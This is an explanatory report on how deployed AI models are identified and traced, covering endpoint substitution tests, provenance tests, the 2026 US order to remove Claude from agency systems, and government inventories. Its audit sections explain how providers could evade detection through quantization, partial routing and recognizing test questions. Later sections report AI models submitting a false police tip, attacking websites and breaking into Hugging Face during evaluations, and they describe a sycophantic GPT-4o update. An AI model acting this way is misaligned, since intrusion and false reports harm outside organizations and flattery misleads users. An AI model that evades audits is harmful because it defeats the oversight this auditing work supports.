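An endpoint can fail model equality testing while running the right weights. Providers often add a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the model reads before the user's message, and this changes the wording of its answers. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave each of five models three system prompts without changing the weights. The test wrongly reported a different model in ten of the 15 cases. A system prompt consisting of a single space caused this error for three of the five models.

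A second test, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), did little better, with eight false alarms. An API is the interface through which software sends requests to a model. The test checks how likely a local copy of the model would have been to choose the endpoint's words, so it works only for models the tester can run.

Wang and colleagues' own test ignores wording and instead records which of several equivalent tools, such as three calendar programs, the model picks. System prompts caused one false alarm in 15, and the test still told apart all 630 pairs of different models. It accepted seven of nine commercial endpoints as genuine, while model equality testing accepted one. The providers do not disclose what they run, so nobody can say which verdicts were right. But some of the 11 endpoints that failed in 2024 may have been serving Meta's weights behind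 a hidden prompt.

### Audits in 2025 and 2026

*Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) describes a test that finds which of 94 known models an endpoint's answers most resemble. The test collects one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a poet" and compares them with counts of each model's earlier answers. With forty answers, it identifies the right model 92.5% of the time. In October 2026, Parikh checked 96 endpoints serving 13 open models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers. Answers from 92 of the endpoints matched the advertised model.

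One of the other four was selling Google's Gemma 4 as Llama 4 Maverick. It gave Gemma's answers and identified itself as Gemma, and its billed token counts matched Gemma's tokenizer. On the day of the audit, four of ten Maverick requests that let OpenRouter choose the provider came back with the same token counts. The provider told Parikh that it was serving Meta's official release but did not address the token counts. Six days after Parikh reported the finding, the endpoint was no longer listed.

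Another endpoint was probably running the right model, Kimi K2.5, with its reasoning mode turned off. The remaining two cases are unresolved, and one of them involves Mistral's own API serving a model that Mistral developed.

Parikh also compared each endpoint with other providers of the same model. Of the 96 endpoints, 22 (23%) stood out, including 18 whose answers still matched the advertised model. The 4% figure counts only endpoints whose answers did not match the advertised model. Gao and colleagues' 35% is closer in kind to the 23%, since their test also responds to any measurable difference.

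Unofficial resellers did much worse. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers and tested 24 endpoints at three of them. Eleven endpoints appeared to run a different model from the one advertised. At two resellers, "GPT-5" behaved like GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Four of the 11 apparently served a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered. This is hard to explain as cost-cutting, so the test may have confused closely related models. The test's false-alarm rate was 3% in a trial with known models, but that trial included only three endpoints that served the advertised model.

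These audits show what an endpoint served on the day of the test, but someone investigating a March incident in June needs to know whether the model has changed since March. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour and recorded the log probabilities, the scores a model assigns to possible next tokens. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Two of the providers they contacted did not reply, and two declined to give details. Hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23% of the OpenRouter endpoints they could reach disclose log probabilities.

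*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), by the same four researchers and two others, later removed that requirement. They looked for prompts on which two possible answers are almost tied, so that a tiny change in the model switches its answer. In 23 days, they detected changes at eight of 53 endpoints. Together AI's public log confirmed that at one of these, the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion.

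### Substitutions that escape detection

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested these methods against a provider trying to save money without getting caught. Quantization alone defeated several of them. Some classifiers can tell different models apart by their writing about 98% of the time, but they did no better than guessing when comparing a model with its quantized copy. Asking a model its name is also unreliable, because a system prompt can tell it to give a different one.

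A provider can also send only some requests to the cheaper model. If the cheaper model answers a share a of them, the endpoint's average behavior moves only that fraction of the way toward it. Because the MMD is a squared distance,

MMD for partial substitution = a² × MMD for full substitution.

If a substitute model answers 20% of requests (a = 0.2), the distance is 4% of what it would be if the provider replaced the model completely. Cai and colleagues found that when a quantized copy answered 20% of requests, model equality testing detected the substitution about 5% of the time, which is no higher than the test's false positive rate.

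A newer test, *API-TAIL* (2026), looks for individual answers that would be unusual for the advertised model instead of averaging. With 200 requests, it detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% at each of 26 endpoints that served the advertised model. The substitutes were different models, which are generally easier to detect than quantized copies. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) finds that the chance of detecting 4-bit quantization depends on the model and the questions.

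Providers might also recognize the test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Parikh's questions are public. He suggests keeping a changing set of secret ones but has not tested this defense.

### Attestation by the chip

Cai and colleagues conclude that no software test is reliable against a determined provider, and see more promise in hardware. The provider would run the model in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that protects the software and data inside it from tampering. In a process called attestation, the chip calculates a hash of what it has loaded and signs a statement containing the hash. A customer can then check the signature and compare the hash with one published by the developer.

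Recent Nvidia processors support attestation. In Cai and colleagues' trial with a small Llama model on one processor, it reduced throughput by 15% when the system handled one request at a time and by 3% with 64 at once. Cooperation is a larger obstacle, because providers have to offer attestation, the software has to be open to inspection, and somebody has to publish the hashes. Customers also have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider.

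Attestation would be especially useful for tracing if system cards listed a hash for each model version and customers saved the signed statements with their outputs. An investigator could then trace an output to the exact version without statistical tests.

| Method | What it needs | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing (Gao and colleagues) | A trusted copy or earlier answers | Under $1 per audit | Hidden prompts cause false alarms |
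| Tool choices (Wang and colleagues) | A trusted copy; an endpoint that allows tools | Under $1 per endpoint | Passed a provider that used the real model half the time |
| One-word answers (Parikh) | Earlier answers from known models | $7.20 for the whole audit | Mistakes an unknown model for its nearest relative |
| Log probabilities (Chauvin and colleagues) | Log probabilities and earlier readings | $0.14 a year | Cannot tell what changed |
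| Unusual answers (*API-TAIL*) | A local copy of the model | Under $0.16 plus a few minutes of computing | Weaker against some substitutes |
| Attestation (Cai and colleagues) | Suitable chips, published hashes, a willing provider | 3% to 15% of output | Useless if the provider declines |

Academic researchers did all of these audits. Chauvin and colleagues wrote in 2025 that regulators assess a model once and then assume that the API will keep serving it. Some checking also happens outside academia. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) mentions Kimi Vendor Verifier, a tool that checks third-party hosts of one model family.

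A US agency could already use the cheaper tests, since OMB lets agencies test a vendor's high-impact system by querying it. The agency could save a few hundred answers when it approves a product and compare them with new answers after a complaint. A difference would give the agency a specific question to ask the vendor, though it would not identify the new model.

### Whether one model descends from another

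Related tests can help when a model card omits the parent model or lists the wrong one. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes tests that compare two models' weights. Each layer of a model contains thousands of units whose order is arbitrary, because rearranging them along with their connections does not change the outputs. Two models that start from separate random weights would have similar units in the same positions only by chance, but a fine-tuned model keeps its parent's order.

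The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and measures how well their positions agree. It computes a p-value for each layer from this agreement, then combines the p-values. Zhu and colleagues tried it on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same design. It found all 69 related pairs, including pairs with a model that had been extensively trained further. The threshold the tester chooses, such as 5%, is the rate at which the test wrongly flags unrelated pairs. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, derives from Llama 2.

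Someone hiding a model's origin could defeat this test by shuffling the units. Zhu and colleagues' second version compares two parts of each layer that must be shuffled together. It again separated the related pairs from the 141 unrelated ones, even after the researchers had retrained a layer from scratch. However, its p-values have no mathematical guarantee. Neither version detects distillation, because a distilled model starts from its own random weights. A positive result does not show which model came first, or whether both descend from a third.

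*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) tests models available only through an endpoint by comparing outputs. The tester sends many random prompts to the suspect model and its possible parent and counts how often their answers match. Unrelated models sometimes give the same answer too, so the tester also counts the suspect's matches with several unrelated models. If the suspect matches its possible parent on 450 of 1,000 prompts and the most similar unrelated model on 350, chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

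The significance threshold limits false alarms caused by chance, but the result still depends on the comparison models. Zhu and colleagues found that, by one measure of output distance, Llama 2 was closer to the separately trained first Llama than to its own descendant, Code Llama. A tester who used that measure with the first Llama for comparison would have missed that Code Llama came from Llama 2. Parikh found that Writer's Palmyra X5, which has no publicly named base model, and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B are each other's closest match, but he does not treat this as proof of descent.

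### When a mismatch does harm

A mismatch means the record does not fully describe the service, but not necessarily that users are worse off. In Gao and colleagues' audit, the MMD between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in the difference between their scores on a coding test. Cai and colleagues found that an 8-bit copy of Llama 3 70B scored 77.8% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 78.2% for the original. A customer might reasonably accept that difference for a lower price, if the provider disclosed it.

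An endpoint can also pass an identity test and still perform badly. Zhang and colleagues tested three resellers, and at each one the endpoint sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash was identified as that model. Yet these endpoints answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service. The study does not establish the cause.

An investigator therefore has to test the task that failed. For the benefits claimant, that means sending her medical file with the same instructions several times to both the vendor's endpoint and a trusted copy of the model. If both regularly leave out the diagnosis, the model or the instructions are probably at fault, and the developer's documentation is worth reading. If only the vendor's endpoint does, the investigator should ask the vendor what it is running.

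## The 2026 order to remove Claude from US government systems

In February 2026, President Trump ordered US agencies to stop using the products of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The agencies had to work out where Claude was running, whereas an endpoint test begins with a service the tester already knows about. They would need to do the same search if Anthropic announced a serious fault in its models.

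The order followed a contract dispute in which the Defense Department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to drop its terms against using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

The removal was easier than most forward traces in one respect, because officials only had to identify the supplier. Tracing a fault can also require identifying the model version, since a fault may affect one version and not the next.

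### Deadlines and court rulings

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reproduces the original directives. On the afternoon of February 27, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Defense Department and others in a similar position six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Anthropic would be designated a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

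Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, issued instructions for carrying out the order in a memo dated March 6 (March 5 according to the court). The memo gave the military 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Contractors had the same period to stop using them on defense work. Davies issued a nearly identical memo on April 2, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1*. It restarted the 180 days, moving the deadline from September 2 to September 29.

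On March 26, between the two memos, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the directives. The administration then allowed government employees and contractors to keep using Claude, according to a court filing reported in China Daily's *Court rebuffs Anthropic in AI battle with Pentagon* (2026). But Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend that designation. As MeriTalk explains, Anthropic could therefore keep working with civilian agencies but not on defense contracts.

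The later rulings also conflict. On August 27, Lin found the directives unlawful. On September 25, the appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In October, 17 former national security officials asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*, 2026).

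The order applied to civilian agencies for only 27 days before Lin blocked it, so they may never have finished their search. Trump's post also gave no procedure for checking whether an agency had found every use of Claude.

### Licenses that agencies could switch off

Agencies acted fastest on the accounts they controlled themselves. The Department of Health and Human Services had given all its staff access to Claude in December 2025, under a deal that cost each agency $1 a year. On the day of the order, the department's deputy chief AI officer told staff that it was disabling Claude, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access the same day, as did the General Services Administration on USAi, a platform where agencies try out AI models. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on March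 3, and the Treasury had removed Claude from its systems by the end of that week.

None of these steps required an inventory. An agency that holds a license or runs the platform can cut off access from a single point without knowing who uses the model or why, which is what it would want in an emergency. If Claude had been faulty, however, the agency would also have had to find the work staff had already done with it. HHS told staff it would preserve their user history, and that search would have started there.

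An agency's public inventory may omit AI use that the agency knows about. The Treasury's inventory did not mention Claude, yet a department spokesman said that roughly 100 of its engineers had been using Anthropic's products for coding, according to FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*. The omission may have been within the rules, because generating code is one of the 20 common uses that agencies can report in bulk. The department evidently counted its users from some other source, perhaps its license records.

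Access controls work less well when someone else runs the software. Leaders at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered firewall blocks to keep all DHS users from reaching Anthropic's tools. These blocks stop an employee's computer from connecting to Claude directly, but a contractor's server outside the department's network could still send the employee's request to Claude and return the answer.

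The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's AI. This instruction covered more than a firewall could, but the teams had to identify the affected work themselves.

### What reporters found in the inventories

Journalists consulted the public inventories within hours of the order. FedScoop named three uses of Claude listed in them: report writing at the Department of Commerce, a coding pilot at the Energy Department's Idaho National Laboratory, and document summaries at Customs and Border Protection. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* drew more on public announcements and cited an inventory entry only for OPM. It also listed HHS, two of the Energy Department's national laboratories, and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which had used Claude to help plan a drive on Mars.

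FedScoop then reviewed the 2025 inventories of 20 agencies and found that about half mentioned Claude or Anthropic. Government Executive had counted 25 mentions of Claude across all the inventories, which is few for a product that one department had offered to its entire staff.

The form has no field for the model, but some entries named it anyway. NASA wrote that two chatbots, one at Goddard Space Flight Center and one planned for Langley Research Center, used Claude Sonnet 3.5. VA attributed a cybersecurity tool to Andesite AI and explained that it used Claude Sonnet through Amazon's Bedrock service. A search of only the vendor names for Anthropic would have missed the VA tool, but a full-text search for "Claude" would have found it.

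FedScoop calls its own count "almost certainly an undercount", partly because some agencies may have listed only the company that supplied Claude to them, such as Palantir, Amazon or Google.

The biggest gap in the public inventory was the Defense Department, which was at the center of the dispute and is exempt from the inventory. Defense and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, but outsiders could find out less about the Defense Department's use than about any other department's.

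FedScoop and Axios used the inventories to identify affected agencies, but neither describes an agency using its own inventory to find where it used Claude. An agency would have had good reason to start there, since the inventory could at least have given it a list of people to call.

### Tools that use several models

StateChat, the State Department's internal chatbot, uses Palantir's software and more than one company's models. Thousands of employees use it to summarize, draft and translate. A person with direct knowledge of the system told FedScoop that officials would remove Claude from it and that the order had vindicated the decision to build on several models.

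Using several models makes it easier to remove one but harder to trace an earlier answer to the model that produced it. If an employee finds a serious mistranslation from January, the inventory entry for StateChat cannot show whether it came from Claude or another model. That requires a log of which model handled each request. The log matters more once Claude is removed, because nobody can then repeat the request in StateChat to see whether Claude makes the same mistake.

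A State Department official also told colleagues, in an internal message, to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub", meaning a subcontractor. Contract records can help with this if the agency knows its contractors' suppliers. They are less useful when a contractor has bought access to Claude on its own account.

### Claude inside contractors' software

Contractors' products were the hardest to search, and the Defense Department had to ask the contractors themselves. On July 9, the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find every use of Anthropic's products in their systems, report it through an online form by August 1, and remove it by September 1. Breaking Defense points out that software companies often subcontract to each other or work as partners, so a user may not be able to tell that an application relies on Anthropic.

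A self-report form can reveal uses that no existing record covers, but contractors may not know what their suppliers use, or may hesitate to report a use if doing so could lose them a contract. The laboratory could have estimated how many uses the forms missed by checking them against a second source, such as network logs or suppliers' invoices, as researchers do when they compare a public register with an independent list.

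Companies also disagreed about what counted as using Claude. Washington Technology's *Vendors struggle to navigate the Anthropic ban's fallout* describes Labrynth, whose software helps customers with permits and compliance. Labrynth had built its products on Claude and switched them to Google's Gemini after the order, but its staff kept using Claude for coding and design. An industry representative said that other companies used Claude only to review code or test its security and could not tell whether the ban applied to them.

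Hegseth's announcement covered all business with Anthropic. But government lawyers later told the court that the designation applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a defense project, according to the legal note *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The lawyers said it did not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general license to write software for a national security system. In July, the laboratory again asked for the removal of all Anthropic products and services.

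Two contractors with identical systems could therefore have submitted different reports if they followed different definitions. Tracing a faulty model would require its own definition. For instance, if the fault made Claude write insecure code, the most important products to find would be those containing code it had written, even if they never called the model.

Anthropic could not have supplied a complete list either. Lin found it undisputed that the company cannot see the Defense Department's prompts or directly observe how the department uses its models. Anthropic's role on the department's systems ends when it hands the model to the department or a main contractor. IBM and Writer told the Transparency Index researchers that they have similarly limited visibility into their own customers' use.

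### Time spent searching and time spent replacing

The Pentagon spent more than six months on the removal, but much of that time went to finding substitutes rather than locating Claude. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that Claude appeared only in certain tightly controlled parts of the classified network, on top of existing software. The officials who ran those systems presumably knew where it was.

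They may also have known which version they had. According to the District Court, a Claude model in use does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot alter it remotely. Each new model completely replaces the old one after the department and its cloud providers have tested it. Approving each model would normally leave a record of what ran and from when, which is more than a civilian inventory entry provides, but the public cannot see these records.

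Replacing the model was slower. In March, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to begin moving away from the Anthropic products then used in military operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that in June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified systems.

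On September 10, Under Secretary Emil Michael said about 90% of the transition was complete and the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that all work on the Maven Smart System, a military platform from Palantir, had moved "months ago". Michael did not say what the 90% was a share of. If it was a share of the uses the department had found, it would exclude any the search had missed.

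Even within Maven, users probably stopped using Claude on different dates. Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* reports that a Marine Corps colonel said on March 20 that his service would not use Claude in the system. Michael gave no date for the other services. Someone investigating a Maven output from April would need to know which service produced it and which model that service was using that day.

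Passing the order on to contractors took longer than the time allowed for either searching for Claude or removing it. The Air Force issued its own order, less than a page long, on May 21, 49 days after the second Pentagon memo. The research laboratory sent its notice another 49 days later, 132 days after Hegseth's announcement, although some contractors had heard from the laboratory earlier. The notice gave contractors 23 days to search and report and another 31 to remove what they found.

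| Kind of use | How officials or reporters located it | Time to locate | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct licenses | The agency controlled the accounts | Hours to days | Short for Treasury's engineers, who had other coding tools |
| Uses named in civilian inventories | Reporters searched the text | Hours | Varied; NASA planned to use the six months |
| StateChat | Officials knew which models it used | Days at most | Probably short, since it already had other models |
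| Classified military systems | Few, tightly controlled installations | Probably short | At least six months |
| Contractors' software | Contractors searched and filled in a form | 23 days allowed, starting in July | 31 more days allowed |

Legal uncertainty probably caused some of the delay. The legal basis for the removal changed twice in six weeks, and an official might reasonably have waited before asking contractors to start a search that a judge could cancel. Instructions in a safety emergency would presumably be clearer, but they would still have to pass down the same hierarchy.

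### Whether agencies knew where Claude was running

VentureBeat reported soon after the order that most agencies did not know where their workflows used Anthropic's models, but the article cited no survey of agencies. It relied on a Panorays survey of 200 corporate security chiefs, 15% of whom said they had full visibility into their software supply chains, and a BlackFog survey of 2,000 workers, 49% of whom had adopted AI tools without their employer's approval. It also quoted Merritt Baer, an executive at the AI security company Enkrypt AI, who expected that a typical company would have to map its AI dependencies from scratch.

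Vendors with a commercial interest in the problem conducted these surveys, which describe private companies. Some of the government's own records are better evidence. On March 2, three days after HHS switched off Claude for its staff, its AI office told the technology chiefs of its divisions to start identifying which systems depended on Anthropic and what could replace them. The department could disable its own chatbot at once, but its AI office apparently had no complete list of the applications that relied on Claude. Alternatively, the office may have known which systems used Claude and still needed to find out what would break without it.

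Trade associations told the court that their members had no clear guidance on products that contained work done with Anthropic's help, and that the order had disrupted their workflows. In July, the Air Force laboratory was still asking contractors to search their systems. In an earlier case, the Internal Revenue Service had not known that its identity-check contractor used AI at all, so it could hardly have known which company's models were involved.

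The agencies that acted on the first day did know about their direct use of Claude, and the Treasury could count its users. FedScoop found that roughly half of the 20 inventories mentioned Claude or Anthropic. The evidence supports a narrower claim than VentureBeat's: agencies generally knew about the Claude they had bought themselves, but some did not know about the Claude inside other companies' products. Nobody has measured how many agencies were unaware of this indirect use.

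### A model field or a list of components

If the federal inventory had included a field for the model, reporters could have filtered the government-wide file for Claude instead of searching free text, and VA's cybersecurity tool would have appeared in the results even if nobody had volunteered the details. The field would need to accept several models, because of tools such as StateChat, and agencies would have to update it when a vendor switched models, as Labrynth did.

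A field naming the underlying model would not have helped with systems that had no inventory entry. The Defense Department would still have been exempt, and the Treasury could still have reported its coding tools in bulk. An agency can fill in the field for a purchased product only if the vendor tells it which model the product uses.

An AI bill of materials, the machine-readable list of a system's components, addresses that last problem because the supplier writes it. For example, an agency might buy a case-management system that sends documents to another company's summarizing service, which runs on Claude. The case-management system's list would name the summarizing service, whose own list would name Claude and its version. If both companies had to supply their lists in the same format, the agency could search all its products for Claude in minutes.

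The method fails if either company's list is incomplete or out of date. It also misses any company that used Claude only to write or check its code, since no model remains in the finished product. If a product chooses among several models for each request, the list would show that it could call Claude, but not whether it did on a particular day.

Baer recommends that an organization instead log which of its services call which models, and with what kinds of data. For tracing an individual output, such a log is better evidence than a list of components. But an organization can log only the traffic that passes through its own systems, so it would still need the supplier's list or logs for anything further down the chain. She also suggests cutting off the most important AI supplier in a test environment for 48 hours and noting what stops working. An agency could use this test to find undocumented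 dependencies, at least in the systems it can copy.

AI bills of materials do not yet seem to be common. If its contractors had already been supplying them, the Air Force laboratory would have had less need for a search and a form. Erfan and colleagues generated the lists for their Hugging Face study themselves, and those lists describe models, while the agencies needed lists for products built on models. Claude is also a closed model, so an outsider could not generate such a list by examining its files. The vendor would have to provide it, and an agency can best insist on this before it signs the contract.

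## How particular failures and deployments were located

When agencies removed Claude, they knew from the start which company's models to look for. In most traces, somebody first has to notice a system or a fault. The questions for each case below are who noticed, how long it took, which record identified the system, and whether an inventory or card helped.

### A face recognition app on agents' phones

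Mobile Fortify is a phone app that US immigration agents use to identify people. An agent photographs a face or an identity document, or takes contactless fingerprints, and the app sends the data to CBP. CBP's systems search government records and return possible matches. DHS's *Mobile Fortify* entry for ICE lists the app as operational from May 20, 2025. The technology news site 404 Media revealed the app about a month later.

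DHS first listed Mobile Fortify in the inventory it posted in late January 2026, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). The department's previous inventory dated from July 2025, when agents had been using the app for about two months. The listing came about eight months after agents began using the app and seven months after the press reported on it.

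Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* describes the inventory entry as the first official confirmation that Mobile Fortify relies on technology from NEC, a Japanese electronics company. The entry also gave a start date, so someone whom an agent scanned in June 2025 could now show that ICE regarded the app as operational by then.

FedScoop used the entry to report that ICE was running a high-impact tool before finishing its safeguards. ICE had marked the impact assessment, independent review, fail-safe and appeal process as in progress, along with pre-deployment testing, even though it had deployed the tool eight months earlier. ICE still had until April to finish, so the answers did not prove a violation. But reporters learned about the unfinished work directly from the entry, which makes this one of the clearer cases of an inventory exposing a problem.

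Democratic legislators who wanted to limit misuse of the app had begun to scrutinize it after 404 Media's report, and FedScoop was already describing their concerns when the inventory came out. The inventory entry gave them a supplier and a date to ask about.

The ICE entry has no product name, model or version. NEC sells face recognition under several names, including NeoFace and NeoFace Reveal, so the company's name alone does not identify the software. ICE wrote that it does not own the matching models and did not train, test or evaluate them, and it referred readers to CBP's entry for the same app. The cross-reference helps a little, but someone the app misidentified would need ICE's entry for the encounter and CBP's for the model.

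Biometric Update points out that no entry describes the whole path from the app to CBP's databases and then to travel or enforcement decisions. Its reporter had to infer the connections by reading several entries together. The same databases support identity checks at airports and border crossings, so a fault in the matching could affect people who never met an ICE agent.

According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain*, GAO found in February that DHS's January inventory contained the required information, but the records give little detail on how well the immigration enforcement tools perform. The inventory could meet the requirements without that detail because OMB does not ask for test results on its form.

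A federal inventory also does not cover how local agencies use a tool that a federal agency shares with them. Cox (2026), in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, reported that ICE plans to give potentially more than a thousand agencies access to a face recognition app that verifies immigration status. Local police departments do not submit entries to the federal inventory, so if one of them detained somebody because of a false match, the inventory would at best describe ICE's own use of the app.

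### A reported error without a certain match

Early in 2026, NBC News reported that an error in an AI résumé-screening tool had led ICE to send recruits to offices without training them. FedScoop looked for the tool in the new inventory and found an "AI-Assisted Resume Screening Tool", which uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to score candidates. FedScoop could not determine whether this was the tool in NBC's report.

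The entry is more informative than most because it identifies a model family, but the trace still failed because nothing connected the reported error to the entry. ICE gave January 2026 as the start date, so an earlier error would suggest that a different tool was involved or that the date was wrong. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that high-profile uses need thorough descriptions. A use case ID in ICE's reply to reporters would have settled the matter faster.

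Government records were more useful in dating the Bureau of Indian Affairs' use of Clearview AI, another face recognition service. Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*, found from the bureau's records that the service was in operation months before a notice sought six accounts for missing-person investigations. The records did not identify a fault in the service, but anyone relying on the notice alone would have dated the deployment too late.

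### Claude's actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, describes things its model Claude did on outside servers and websites, including submitting sensitive forms that it should not have submitted. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

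One form was on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 had the task of inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of a suspect.

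Anthropic told the police about the tip on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip was submitted. The police said the delay in detecting and reporting the tip was two months and called it "unacceptable". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had been unaware of the tip. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators.

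The case depended on matching two records. Anthropic could quote Claude's instructions and the wording of the tip, so it evidently had a log of the session. The police had the submission itself, but they could hardly have started the trace, because the quoted text contained nothing to suggest that an AI had written it and the spam label made it unlikely that anyone would read the submission.

Two earlier reviews show how a developer can search its logs for such actions. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test. Fortune (2026) reported on July 31 that the disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents involving outside organizations.

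Anthropic later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and counted four incidents in all, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. The wider search covered roughly 3,400 times as many records but found only one more incident. The first review was efficient because Anthropic could pick out the runs that might have had internet access. To do that, a developer has to record how it configured each test as well as what the model wrote.

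Anthropic also used the logs to identify the models. The Next Web reports that one incident involved Claude Mythos 5, another an unreleased research model, and another Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked the same company's website in four separate runs. All four incidents occurred in evaluations built by the same outside partner, so investigators can check everything else that partner built.

However, a log is useful only if someone reads it. Anthropic had recorded the July incidents but did not look for them until another company's disclosure gave it a reason to. The police likewise did not discover the false tip for weeks, although it was recorded at both the sending and receiving ends.

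System cards could not have located these actions because Anthropic publishes each card when it releases the model. The company describes the October report as part of an effort to publish findings about model behavior more often. It did not name the affected organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This precaution is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from comparing most of the cases with a website's own records. The Philadelphia case is an exception because the police spoke publicly.

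### Faults in how Anthropic served Claude

In August and early September 2025, Claude users complained that its answers had become worse or inconsistent. The complaints at first looked like normal variation in performance, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic eventually found three separate bugs in the systems that ran the models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the bugs sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code in some answers, and made the system choose lower-quality responses too often. Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice the problems.

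The most useful public record was Anthropic's status page. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, quotes its entries from September 9. One bug had affected a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from August 5 to September 4, with a greater impact from August 29. Another had affected some Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 requests from August 26 to September 5. The entries gave users these dates and model names about five weeks after the first bug began.

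With those details, a customer can partly trace a bad answer to its cause. The first bug could explain a bad answer from Sonnet 4 on August 20, but neither of these two bugs explains one from Haiku 3.5 on that date. Even the Sonnet 4 customer cannot tell whether a particular request was among the small percentage affected, because Anthropic would need a log of how it had processed the request to determine that. InfoQ notes that the company ran Claude on three hardware platforms, so two people using the same model at the same time may have received answers from different equipment.

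Anthropic also had to correct its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), adding on September 12 that the second bug had affected Claude Opus 3. An Opus 3 customer who had checked the page on September 9 would have wrongly ruled out that bug. Anthropic published a full technical account by September 17.

A model card would have helped little, because it describes a model and these faults arose in serving it. Tests that compare an endpoint with a trusted reference suit the problem better, but they too may miss a fault that affects few requests. They also cannot reveal a provider's motive. Anthropic denied reducing quality in response to demand or server load, in a passage that Willison quotes, and outside testers could have measured the decline but not determined whether that denial was true.

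### The flattering version of GPT-4o

OpenAI intentionally changed GPT-4o in April 2025, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please users. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including one that rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. In its early assessment, the company concluded that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI had the training records it needed to make this assessment.

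Before release, a few of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. But the company's release checks included no test for sycophancy, its other evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model, so it released the update. Two days of early usage data and user feedback then made the problem clear.

The name GPT-4o covered several different arrangements within less than a week:

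| Dates in 2025 | What users of GPT-4o in ChatGPT received |
|---|---|
| April 24 to 25 | The old version or the update, as OpenAI released it in stages |
| April 25 to late April 27 | The update |
| Late April 27 to April 28 | The update with a changed system prompt |
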